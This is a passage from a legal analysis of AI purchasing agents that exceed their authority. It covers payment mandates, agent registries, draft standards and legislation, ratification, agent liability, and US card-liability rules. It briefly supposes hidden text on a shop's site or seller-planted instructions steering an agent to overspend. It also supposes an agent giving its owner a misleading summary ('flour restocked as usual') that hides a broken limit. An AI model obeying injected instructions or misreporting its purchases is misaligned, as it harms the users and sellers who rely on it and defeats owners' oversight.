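Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, focuses on purchases. Its basic record is the mandate, a signed statement of what the user has agreed to. If the user is present, the seller signs a list of the goods and their price, and the user then signs the same list. This is close to proof of authority for a single order, because the user has approved the exact terms.

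A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance. In the protocol's first version, this mandate contained the instruction in ordinary words and machine-readable fields such as the permitted sellers and products and an expiry time. The agent may then complete a purchase that meets the conditions. A seller who is unsure whether an order meets them can require the user to confirm it. The card network and the bank learn from a separate payment mandate that an AI agent was involved.

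Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for passwordless login, also wants agents' purchases to carry proof of what a person authorised and within what limits. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he describes this proof as a condition for the growth of such purchases. An intent mandate provides that proof for the fields that software can read. The part in ordinary words proves only what the user wrote, which may not be what the user meant.

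#### AULA's registry and legal envelope

Blycha and colleagues argue that login standards establish whether software may use a resource, but not who is legally responsible for the software or under what authority it acts. Under their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), the bakery would register its agent with an independent registry. The public record would show that an identified legal person is responsible for the agent, without naming that person. The registrar would know the name, and the agent would reveal it to the businesses it deals with.

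The bakery would then write the £2,000 limit into a document in both ordinary legal language and matching code. A separate service would issue the agent a "legal envelope", a signed package setting out the agent's authority under the document. Software outside the agent would check each order before it was placed and block any over the limit. If the order passed, the agent would show the mill the relevant part of the envelope, tied to that one order. The mill would compare it with the registry's signed records, which it could store locally. It would check that the agent is registered, that the credential is genuine and in date, and that the records show no revocation.

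An agent that delegated work to another agent could pass on only part of its own authority, and the bakery would remain responsible for the second agent's acts. This is the most complete of the digital methods but also the least developed. Blycha and colleagues leave the detailed message format for later work.

| Method | Which agent? | For whom? | Within what limits? | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
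| Duty to disclose an AI | Only that it is an AI | No | No | No |
| Agent card | Yes, if signed | The operator, not the user | Skills only | No |
| South and colleagues' tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the token states them | Yes, by expiry date and revocation check |
| Payment mandates | Partly | The user who signed | One order, or conditions set in advance | Until the expiry time |
| AULA | Yes | Yes, to the seller | Yes, if the envelope states them | Yes, with some delay |

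A seller who receives one of these credentials can still be deceived. In a story that Blycha and colleagues take from the historian Sima Qian, a general named Jin Bi received an order backed by a matching half-tally but doubted it, because the messenger, who had come to replace him, arrived with only one carriage. The tally had been stolen. A mill that receives an absurd order with a valid credential likewise has reason to question it.

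### Standards and the AI AGENT Act

In December 2026, several standards bodies were still working on how AI agents should show their authority. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth and many other internet standards, had competing proposals. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, reports that two groups independently named their designs AAuth. Dick Hardt's version is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which publishes a widely used login standard. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version would extend OAuth. An IETF working group is developing a third design, the AI Identity Management System.

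Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion at the IETF does not amount to approval. Participants also haven't settled what they want to identify. After the IETF's San Francisco meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone needs to identify an agent, and what doing so means for the people it acts for. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told the US government that people expect more detailed control over AI agents than existing identity systems can yet provide.

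The government body it was addressing, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is at an earlier stage. In February its cybersecurity centre asked how businesses might identify agents and which standards they could use, in a concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments to help decide what the project should cover.

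NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that companies can already give their own agents separate identities and short-lived, narrow credentials. This is harder with consumers' agents, because many people hand over their passwords. If the bakery's owner did this, the agent would look like the owner to the mill, which would have no limit to check. The FIDO Alliance is working on linking an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST describes this work as still in its early phases.

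Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act, on 21 July. It would give people a right to use AI agents on large online platforms. Warner's June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covered agents that a user has expressly authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", and would have required their providers to register with the FTC. The draft also gave NIST 180 days to identify or develop standards, including ones for credentials that show an agent's limits and for telling platforms immediately when a user revokes them.

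The draft would have applied to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so it would not have covered a flour mill's website. A larger gap is that, even for the platforms it covers, the bill does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A platform might therefore be told an agent's limits clearly and still not know the consequences of ignoring them. The bill was pending before the Senate's commerce committee when the firm wrote.

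### Should sellers have to check?

Checking an agent's limits used to cost more than the losses it prevented. Suppose one order in a thousand exceeds the agent's authority, and each one loses the seller £1,000. Checking every order then saves an average of £1 an order, which is less than the cost of a clerk spending twenty minutes reading a customer's constitution. Software needs at most 300 milliseconds, according to the A-corp proposal's estimate. If each check costs a penny, sellers should check every order.

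This removes the best argument against holding sellers to limits they could have looked up, but it does not justify restoring constructive notice in its old form. The coke merchant had difficulty partly because nothing in the order directed him to the register. A modern rule should bind sellers to an agent's limits only if the agent sends a credential, or a reference to one, with the order. If the agent doesn't, the bakery should bear the loss, as the Roman owner did when the manager took down the sign. The duty to disclose that one is an AI would help here, because the seller would then know when to ask for a credential.

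The rule should also protect sellers who check. If the mill checks the order and is told that the agent may place it, the bakery should not be able to rely on a different limit in a private email. That gives sellers a reason to check, which the English rule never did. A seller should lose this protection if it has other grounds for suspicion, or if it caused the agent to exceed its limits by planting instructions for it. An A-corp's certified acts, by contrast, would bind it in every case.

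American law already has a limited rule of this kind in section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. If two businesses have agreed on a security procedure and only one follows it, the one that did may be able to avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. South and colleagues compare their tokens to such a procedure. If the bakery and the mill had agreed that the mill would check every order, the bakery could argue that the £3,000 order was an error of this sort. That argument is uncertain because the Act deals with changes and errors in electronic records, and the order may have reached the mill exactly as the agent wrote it, so a clause in their supply contract would be safer.

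Strangers have no such contract, so a general duty to check would need legislation. A register alone would not create one. Blycha and colleagues note that in some land systems, registration confers ownership, whereas a register of security interests in other property sets the order in which creditors rank. In each case the effect comes from the rules that accompany the register, so a register of agents' limits would also need a rule on what a seller loses by not checking it.

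#### Vague instructions

Many instructions are too vague for a computer to check. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reorder "the usual" printer toner. That could mean the last toner bought, the one bought most often or the employer's approved brand. If the toner is out of stock, the agent may choose a substitute from a new seller and pay extra for overnight delivery. Even if the seller has a valid login, a valid payment and an order within the spending limit, the user can still say they did not ask for this purchase.

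South and colleagues propose that an AI model translate such instructions into precise rules for the user to review. This works better for resources, such as folders or websites, than for open-ended tasks. The model may also mistranslate an instruction, and users may miss the mistake, especially in a long list of rules.

Despite this objection, sellers could still be responsible for checking the limits that software can read. The mill could have to check the £2,000 ceiling and the 30 days' credit, while what the owner meant by "ingredient" would matter only if the mill knew about it or the order was plainly suspicious. This would encourage the bakery to replace "ingredients" with a list of products. If it prefers to leave the word open, it should bear any loss from the agent's interpretation, because the mill cannot supply a better one.

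If the five £1,800 flour orders go to five different mills, none of the mills can tell from a fixed credential how much of a daily limit the agent has already used. Each would have to check the running total with a service run by the bakery or its bank.

#### Sellers without the software

A small mill may take orders by email and have no system that can read a delegation token. Ulpian had little sympathy for customers who could not read, but he required the owner to write in a language that local people understood. A sensible modern equivalent would depend on the systems that similar sellers ordinarily use. An online marketplace could reasonably be required to check credentials several years before a mill with five employees is.

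Many small sellers already rent their online shops and payment systems from larger companies, which could add the check for all of them. Until then, the ordinary rules of apparent authority should still apply to a mill without the software. It might have to read a limit written plainly in the email, but not one in an attachment its computer cannot open. The narrower standard powers modelled on the Prokura would also help, since a person can remember what "routine purchasing up to £1,000" means.

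If the duty to check came too early, small sellers might refuse all orders from AI agents and so lose business to the large platforms that could afford to comply.

#### Delays in revocation

A genuine credential can be out of date. Suppose the bakery discovers that its agent is malfunctioning and revokes the agent's authority, but the mill's copy of the records has not been updated. In AULA, a seller who does not know of the revocation can rely on the credential until it expires, so the expiry time limits how long the bakery remains exposed to new orders. If the agent can place a £2,000 order every minute and its credential has an hour left, the bakery could face sixty more orders, worth £120,000. With five minutes left, it could face five more, worth £10,000.

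An agent with a short-lived credential must keep renewing it and cannot trade if the service that issues it goes down. NIST also warns that many people now give agents long-lived passwords and keys, stored in unprotected files. For a large order, the mill could make a live check as well, while a £40 order for yeast might not need one.

The law still has to allocate any loss that arises during the delay. The bakery should bear it if the mill checked the credential and it had not expired, because the bakery chose how long the credential would last. German law protects outsiders for up to fifteen days after the end of a Prokura is published. Software could shorten that period to minutes but could not eliminate it.

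#### The buyer's ceiling

A buyer who publishes a spending limit also tells sellers how much they might be able to charge. Suppose the mill normally charges £1,600 for a delivery of flour. If its pricing software detects that the bakery's agent may spend £2,000, the mill might charge £1,990 instead, and the bakery's safeguard would have cost it £390. Showing only part of a credential does not help if the seller needs to see the limit.

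The mill, however, needs to know only whether this order is within the limit, not the limit itself. It could send the proposed £1,600 order to the bakery's checking service, which would answer only yes or no. After a yes, the mill would know that the limit is at least £1,600, but not whether it is £1,700 or £17,000.

A mill that may ask repeatedly whether an order is within the agent's limit can work out the limit. If it knows only that the limit is below £10,000, it starts by asking about an order for £5,000. It gets a no, then another no at £2,500, a yes at £1,250, a yes at £1,875 and a no at about £2,190. These five answers narrow the limit to a range of just over £300. Each further question halves the range, and fourteen questions in total are enough to find the limit to the nearest pound. At 300 milliseconds each, they take about four seconds.

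The service could allow each seller three questions a day, but five mills that shared their answers would have fifteen. It could instead require every question to be a binding offer to sell. That would stop idle probing, but a mill could still start high and lower its price until the service approved. For example, it might offer the flour at £2,400 and then £2,200, be refused both times, and win approval at £2,000. If approval completes the sale, the mill has sold at or near the ceiling.

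A better safeguard is to let the mill ask only about an order the bakery's agent has already agreed to and signed. The service would then confirm a price the agent had accepted, and would never bargain on its behalf. This works only if the agent does not accept £2,400, so the bakery should give it a separate target price. The service could also reject any price more than, say, 15% above what the bakery last paid, without giving a reason. The mill would then learn little about the £2,000 limit from a refusal at £1,900.

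How much the bakery loses if its price ceiling leaks depends on whether it can buy elsewhere. If three mills are quoting for the same flour, a mill that raises its price to £1,990 will probably lose the order. A buyer with only one possible supplier has more reason to keep its ceiling secret.

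## What happens to a deal outside the limits

Even with good checks, some orders above an agent's limit will reach a seller. If the mill has already delivered the £3,000 of flour when the bakery's owner notices, the law has to settle whether the bakery must pay. Existing doctrines give four different answers.

| Outcome | Who carries the loss | Who has reason to check | Where the law uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
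| Void: the deal never takes effect | Whoever would have gained from it, often the seller | Both sides, but mainly the seller | Acts outside a company's objects under *Ashbury*; councils' interest-rate swaps |
| Voidable: it takes effect, but one side may cancel | The side that cannot cancel | The side that cannot cancel | American minors' contracts; contracts obtained by fraud |
| Pending: it has no effect until the principal approves | The seller if the principal refuses, unless the agent can pay | The seller, before shipping | Unauthorised agents in Germany and China; most purchases by German minors |
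| Binding: the principal must perform and may claim from the agent | The principal, unless the agent can pay | The principal, before letting the agent loose | Apparent authority; the German *Prokura* |

Suppose the price of flour has fallen by a tenth since the order, and the delivery is now worth £2,700. If the order is void, the mill takes back flour worth £300 less than the agreed price. The bakery also cannot hold the mill to the order, even if the bakery needs the flour. If the price had risen to £3,300 instead, the mill could have demanded the flour back and sold it to someone else for more.

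If the order is voidable by the bakery, only the bakery can cancel it. The bakery would return the flour if it were worth £2,700 and keep it if it were worth £3,300. If the order is pending, the bakery has a similar choice, but a careful mill would ask the owner before loading the lorry.

If the order is binding, the bakery pays £3,000 for flour worth £2,700. It could recover nothing from the software, but it could try to recover the £300 from a human agent who had placed the order, because section 8.09 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in Open Casebook, requires an agent to act only within actual authority.

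Under the tool rule, the order is binding regardless of what the bakery told its agent. The other outcomes matter if a court or legislature gives an AI agent's limits some effect against sellers, or if the bakery and the mill choose one of those outcomes in their supply contract.

### Approving an order afterwards

A principal who likes an unauthorised deal can ratify it. Ratification gives the act effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority", according to section 4.01 of the Restatement, quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*. The owner can ratify by telling the mill that the bakery will take the flour, or by conduct that reasonably implies consent, such as baking with the flour after seeing the price. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the doctrine to matter for AI agents, because a user who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised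 act may have approved it.

Accepting money connected with a deal does not always amount to approving it. DeMott's *Ratification* describes a 2008 Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund, and the other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by doing so. The court declined to decide that without further investigation, because nothing in the fund's paperwork stated that taking the money would have this effect. A bakery that accepts compensation from its software supplier for an unauthorised order should likewise remain free to reject the order.

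Under section 4.07, the principal must accept the whole transaction or none of it. The bakery cannot keep £2,000 of flour and send back the rest. If the bakery accepts the deal, it also becomes responsible for what the agent said to get it, such as telling the mill that the bakery was about to open ten shops in order to win a discount. Dutch law is more flexible and may require a seller to accept partial approval to reduce its loss. That would suit flour, because the mill can easily resell what the bakery doesn't take.

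The rule treats one large order differently from several small ones. If each of the five £1,800 flour orders is a separate contract, the owner can approve the first and refuse the others. If there is a single £9,000 order, the owner has to accept or refuse the whole six weeks' supply.

Ratification usually ends the principal's claims against the agent for exceeding its authority. American law makes an exception for a principal who ratified only to avoid a loss. By the same reasoning, a bakery that keeps the flour because returning it would cost more should not lose any claim it has against its software supplier.

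Under section 4.05 of the Restatement, an approval also comes too late if the seller has already withdrawn, or if circumstances have changed so much that holding the seller to the deal would be unfair. If a fire destroys the mill's stock on Tuesday, the owner cannot approve Monday's order on Wednesday and demand the flour.

### Unread logs

Under section 4.06, a ratification does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts and did not realise they were missing them. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

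An AI agent can log every price it saw and every message it sent. Suppose the bakery's owner uses the new flour for a week without knowing that the order broke the £2,000 limit, although the owner could have found this out at any time by opening the log.

American courts consider whether the owner had a reason to investigate. In the Ninth Circuit case that the American Law Institute discusses, a marketing company bought lists of phone numbers and texted consumers unauthorised adverts. The plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified the messages. The court found no ratification by a company that did not know of the wrongdoing and had no facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

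On that approach, a warning on line 4,812 of a log is not enough by itself. A £3,000 invoice on the owner's desk is probably enough, because an owner who sees it and carries on as usual has chosen not to ask questions. An alert headed "Order above your limit" should have the same effect once the owner has had a reasonable time to read it.

A court should not apply to AI agents agency law's usual rule that a principal knows what its agent knows. An agent that places an unauthorised order always has the facts about it, so the requirement that the user know those facts would always be met. Users would also have a reason to keep poor logs. But if courts counted only the facts that users had read, users would have a reason to switch off their alerts. Treating users as knowing what is in prominent alerts, but not every line of the log, avoids most of both problems.

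The agent may also write the summary that its owner reads. If it reports "flour restocked as usual" and the owner taps "approve", the owner has not knowingly accepted a price of £3,000. But the mill may receive the approval and turn away another customer. Section 4.08 can then stop the bakery from denying that it ratified the order, because the mill relied on an appearance the bakery had created. An approval screen should therefore take the price, the credit period and the broken limit directly from the order, not from the agent's summary.

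### Forcing an answer

A mill that learns of the £2,000 limit after accepting the order may not know whether to ship. According to DeMott, Belgian law sets no deadline for the bakery to ratify the order, while English law gives it a reasonable time. American law lets the mill withdraw before the bakery ratifies, apparently even if the mill knew from the start that the agent lacked authority. English law does not, because a later ratification takes effect from the date of the order and overrides the withdrawal.

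Under section 177 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*), a contract made by an agent without authority depends on the principal's approval. The mill can end the wait by demanding an answer from the bakery. Like a minor's parents, the bakery then has two weeks to reply, and silence counts as refusal. Under section 178, the mill can also withdraw before the bakery approves, unless the mill knew when it made the contract that the agent lacked authority.

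Article 171 of China's Civil Code, in the translation by China Justice Observer, is similar but allows thirty days. Silence again counts as refusal, and a seller who acted in good faith may withdraw by giving notice. Article 172 makes the contract effective without approval if the seller had reason to believe the agent had authority. A Chinese mill with six months of paid invoices might therefore not need to ask for approval. Article 170 adds that an organisation's internal limits on its human staff's authority have no effect against outsiders who act in good faith.

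The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, let the seller set any reasonable deadline, according to the extract on Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*. That suits software better than a fixed number of days, but a one-hour deadline set at midnight would be unreasonable for a bakery with one owner.

### When the agent cannot pay

If the bakery refuses the order and has done nothing to create apparent authority, the mill would normally seek compensation from the agent. *Collen v Wright* (1857) established this right in English law. Wright, a land agent, had signed a lease of a farm for an owner who had not authorised it. The owner refused to honour the lease, and Collen, the intended tenant, sued him and lost. Collen then recovered his losses from Wright's estate, including the cost of the failed lawsuit, although Wright had honestly believed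 he had authority.

The court held that a person who claims to act for someone else implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so, which lawyers call the implied warranty of authority. In 1929 the New York Court of Appeals described this promise as a "device by which that loss may be placed upon the agent".

Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, an agent who makes a deal without authority is still liable to the outsider unless the principal ratifies the deal, the agent warned the outsider that he was not promising he had authority, or the outsider knew the agent had no authority. Good faith is no defence, as Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, and the damages include the value of the bargain the outsider lost.

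Suppose the mill has wasted £200 on haulage and can resell the returned flour for only £2,700. At common law, an unauthorised human buyer would owe the mill £500, which covers the haulage and the £300 fall in price. Under section 179 of the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, the seller can demand either performance or full damages from an agent who knew that he lacked authority. An agent who did not know owes only what the seller lost by relying on his authority, which here is £200 if the mill had turned away no other buyer.

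In China, a good-faith seller can demand that the agent perform the deal or pay compensation, up to what the seller would have gained if the principal had ratified it. If the seller knew or should have known that the agent lacked authority, the seller and the agent share responsibility in proportion to their fault. This second rule would suit a case where a mill noticed something odd about an order and shipped it anyway.

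None of these claims works against an AI agent, which owns nothing and cannot be a defendant. The economist Eric Rasmusen (2004) thinks the most interesting disputes in agency law are those in which the principal and the outsider must share a loss because the agent cannot pay or it would be inefficient to make him. In *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2001), he recommends placing the loss from a mistaken contract on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

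#### The user

The user is often that person. Here, the bakery wrote the limit and could have put it into the software. But if the bakery had to pay the mill's full £500, a right to refuse the order would be useless, because it would be cheaper to accept the flour and lose £300. If the bakery owed only the £200 of wasted haulage, it could refuse flour it didn't want without leaving the mill out of pocket.

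German law already uses this measure for mistakes. Under sections 119 to 122 of the Code, a person can cancel a declaration that he did not mean to make, or that a messenger or device transmitted incorrectly. He must then compensate anyone who reasonably relied on it, but not for the profit they hoped to make.

#### The deployer

The bakery runs its own agent, but a consumer often uses one that a software company or bank deploys. That provider can add a spending limit or a confirmation step for all its customers at once. It should bear the loss if a customer set a £2,000 limit and the software ignored it, but it has a better defence if the customer wrote only "buy sensibly".

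A court might hold the deployer liable by treating it, rather than its software, as the legal agent. Frankfurt Kurnit points to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that a supplier of applicant-screening software was an agent of the employers who used it. If the same reasoning applied to purchasing, the mill could sue the deployer under section 6.10. The deployer could avoid this liability by telling sellers that it made no promise about its customers' authority, and most deployers probably would.

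#### The developer

The developer of the underlying model cannot know what each bakery told its agent, and if it were liable, it would have to charge every customer for the mistakes of the careless ones. Holding the developer liable makes more sense for a defect that only it can fix, such as a model that regularly ignores clear spending limits. A business can also ask its software suppliers to agree by contract to cover losses from their software's unauthorised acts. Such a clause decides whether the bakery or its supplier bears the loss, but it cannot remove any claim the mill has against the bakery.

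#### The insurer

Insurance would spread the cost, but it would not settle who should buy the policy. If one order in a thousand exceeded its limit and wasted £200, the expected loss would be 20p an order, and the premium would also have to cover the insurer's expenses. Covering every loss in full would give the bakery less reason to set a ceiling, so the insurer would probably require one or make the bakery bear the first part of each loss.

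The seller should recover its wasted costs from the user first, because the seller knows whom it was dealing with and the user chose to delegate. The user should then be able to recover the money from the deployer if the deployer's software broke a limit it was supposed to enforce. Insurance is most useful where neither the user nor the deployer could pay a large claim.

### Mistakes and automated trades

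Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual avoid the effect of an error they made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this rule.

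If the bakery's owner types 300 sacks instead of 30 into the mill's automated website, and the site has no confirmation page, the owner can probably cancel. If the bakery's AI agent makes the same mistake, the rule does not apply because the agent is not an individual, and the bakery must rely on its contract or the general law of mistake. The rule can also work against the bakery. If a clerk at the mill mistypes a price while dealing with the bakery's agent, the clerk may be able to cancel unless the agent offered a chance to correct the error.

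A confirmation page works because a human pauses to read it. An AI agent that places the wrong order because it misread its instructions will probably confirm the order for the same reason. A version of section 10 for AI agents would have to require that the confirmation go to the user, at least for large orders.

#### A price 250 times too high

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned the general law of mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of the market-making trades there, which keep offers available to buyers and sellers. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that fetched outside prices, so it stopped making new offers.

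Six days later, so few offers remained that the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best available price. By then, that was the price offered by B2C2, a trading firm whose program fell back on 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

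B2C2 won its contract claim by four judges to one. The majority held that the customers had made no mistake about the terms of the trades, because both sides' programs had worked as their designers intended. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances.

Even a mistake about the terms would not have been enough by itself. The court would also have asked whether B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and had set out to exploit that. It considered his knowledge up to the moment of the trades, so a programmer who discovers a fault and leaves the program running cannot rely on his earlier ignorance. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program working and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he learned of the fault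 only after the trades.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was in an email Boonen wrote the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown".

On the majority's reasoning, mistake would not release the bakery from the £3,000 order. The owner's belief that the agent would obey the £2,000 limit resembles the customers' belief that the exchange would work. Mance's test would not help the bakery either, because a reasonable miller would see an obvious error in an order for £300,000 but not in one for £3,000.

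The majority confined its approach to programs that always give the same output for the same input. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer with "a mind of its own". Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents, since a court does not have to find a programmer who foresaw the trade. But it gives traders less certainty, because whether a deal stands depends on how a judge would view it. Mance would limit the damage by refusing to undo a deal at the expense of an innocent person who had since bought the goods.

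Businesses can settle the matter in their contract. Quoine had posted a notice on its website saying that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the notice never became part of the contract because Quoine had not done enough to draw users' attention to it. The bakery and the mill could expressly agree that any order over twice the usual size needs a human's confirmation.

### Keeping good bargains and refusing bad ones

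Users who can approve unauthorised orders afterwards have the same free option as a minor who can cancel. DeMott makes this point about human agents, and adds that a principal who may ratify without telling the seller can wait even longer before revealing the decision. A user could set an AI agent's limit at £1, let the agent exceed it on every purchase, and have other software approve only the orders that had gained value.

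A history of approvals gives sellers some protection, because an owner who has accepted ten £3,000 orders suggests by doing so that such orders are allowed. Sellers have a weaker case if the owner approved some orders and refused others, because the owner can cite the refusals as evidence that the limit was real.

Letting the seller withdraw makes the option less valuable, but it also makes deals more likely to fail. If the price of flour rises, the mill's software will withdraw before the bakery approves, and if the price falls, the bakery's software will refuse. A short deadline reduces the option's value without this drawback.

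The user should also have to prove that the limit existed before the order. FBT Gibbons suggests that if nobody can reconstruct how an instruction became a purchase, the loss may fall on whoever was best placed to keep a record. For a private instruction, that party is usually the user or the company running the agent. A limit that the seller received with the order needs little further proof.

Most cases should therefore depend on whether the seller could see the limit. If the limit was hidden, the order should bind the bakery, so that it can't speculate at the mill's expense. If the mill saw the limit and accepted a larger order anyway, the order should stay pending until the owner approves it, and the mill should bear its own haulage costs if it ships before then. If a seller planted instructions that caused the agent to overspend, the user should be able to cancel. The seller has little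 reason to complain about giving the user that option, because it could have avoided doing so by behaving honestly.

Treating orders outside the agent's limits as void is harder to justify, because it would stop an owner from accepting a useful delivery and let either side back out of the deal when the price moved. It suits only purchases that the owner could not lawfully have made personally.

The effect of silence should change once the goods arrive. Before delivery, treating silence as refusal protects an owner who has not seen the request, and the mill still has its flour. After the owner has received both the flour and an invoice showing the price, the same rule would let the bakery see how flour prices moved before deciding whether to accept the deal, while the mill waited. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, treated a principal's failure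 to answer the other party's request as approval, though a later version reversed this. The earlier rule is better for goods that a user has knowingly kept for several days.

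## Who pays when an AI agent makes a payment it was not allowed to make

An AI agent often pays as soon as it orders, so the seller already has the money when the user objects. The user's quickest remedy is then to ask the bank or card company for a refund. Payment law has long covered people who misuse a card or login entrusted to them. The United States has three sets of such rules, and the method of payment determines which applies.

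Suppose the bakery is American and has told its purchasing agent to buy only ingredients, but the agent spends $1,500 on a mixer.

### Credit cards

*§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a US cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It is part of Regulation Z, the credit card rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments. The limit also covers business cards, although an organisation with ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit.

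The bakery loses at most $50 if a thief buys the mixer, but the full $1,500 if the buyer is an employee it gave the card to. Under the official comment, a cardholder is liable when someone they trusted with the card exceeds the cardholder's instructions, unless the cardholder has told the issuer that this person may no longer use the card.

The leading case is *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc* (Newman 1991), from the Second Circuit, a US appeals court. Towers leased a jet and let the chief pilot, Fred Schley, use a card to buy its fuel. A Towers officer testified that he had told Schley to buy fuel only for flights that benefited Towers, and another company had agreed to pay for fuel on charter flights. In 1988, Schley used the card to buy about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights. Towers argued that it owed only $50.

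The court held Towers liable for all the charges because Schley had apparent authority. Pilots customarily carried such cards, and this one bore the jet's registration number. The permitted and forbidden purchases differed only in who the passengers were, which the fuel sellers had no reason to check.

Towers also argued that PHH, the card issuer, had known about the limit. The court called it "totally unrealistic" to expect an issuer to pass on each cardholder's restrictions to numerous merchants. The court said a cardholder who no longer trusted someone should take back the card or cancel it. The current official comment gives notice more effect than the court did, but only if the notice ends a person's permission altogether. Under either approach, telling the issuer "ingredients only" would have no effect.

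The court's reasoning is weaker now that issuers approve or decline most purchases as they happen. An issuer could enforce a limit itself without telling any merchant. But it usually sees the amount and the type of shop, not the goods, so it could not stop the agent from buying a mixer at a wholesaler that also sells flour.

Cardholders can also create apparent authority by paying their bills without reading them. In *DBI Architects v. American Express*, an accounting manager got a card on her employer's account, and the company kept paying statements that listed her charges. The D.C. Circuit (2004) held that the repeated payments eventually gave her apparent authority.

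Consumers can also dispute a credit card purchase on the grounds that they did not accept the goods or that the goods did not arrive as agreed, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) by the law firm Goodwin. Goodwin warns that people who merely dislike what an agent chose may claim one of these grounds. The merchant usually bears the loss, and a merchant with too many disputes may face penalties or lose its payment processor.

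### Debit cards and personal accounts

Regulation E covers electronic payments from accounts that people use mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not protect the bakery's business account. Suppose instead that the owner gives the same agent a personal debit card to buy groceries for her home, and it buys the $1,500 mixer.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. Unlike the credit card rule, this definition does not count apparent authority against the consumer. But it excludes payments by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If a relative buys the mixer with a card lent for groceries, the owner is "fully liable", whatever the shop believed.

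The owner would lose much less if a thief made the payment. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in the Federal Reserve journal Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that a consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. After that the loss can reach $500, and it can be higher if the consumer also fails to report unauthorised payments on a statement within 60 days.

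FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that Regulation E was not written with an agent's standing permission to choose purchases in mind, and that consumers lack protection because the framework is outdated, not because regulators intended it. That is only partly right. The comment on relatives and co-workers shows that regulators did consider people who exceed their instructions, and chose to make the consumer pay. The consumer had picked the person, and the bank could not know what the two had agreed.

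The consumer's remedy is to tell the bank. This works reasonably well when a former partner keeps using a card, but it does little when an AI agent spends $1,500 in one second, before the consumer knows anything is wrong.

### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Regulation E and Regulation Z both define an unauthorised payment as one made by a person other than the customer. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. Regulation Z's definition is similar.

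If a court treats the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's shopping assistant, the owner made the payment and cannot call it unauthorised. A court could instead decide that the company running the agent made the payment, since a company is a person, but the owner would still have to pay the $1,500 because they gave that company the card. The choice matters more if the owner never gave the agent a card and it found the number in an old email. The company would then have had neither the owner's authority nor a card from the owner, so the cap might protect the owner. An owner who keeps the mixer would probably lose that protection because they received a benefit.

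If a fake shop tricks the agent into revealing a card number and then uses it, the payment is probably unauthorised under both regulations. If hidden text on the shop's site makes the agent place the order itself, a credit card may give better protection, because the comment on Regulation Z covers a person who obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. The comment on Regulation E mentions only a person who obtained the card or login through fraud.

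### Bank transfers by businesses

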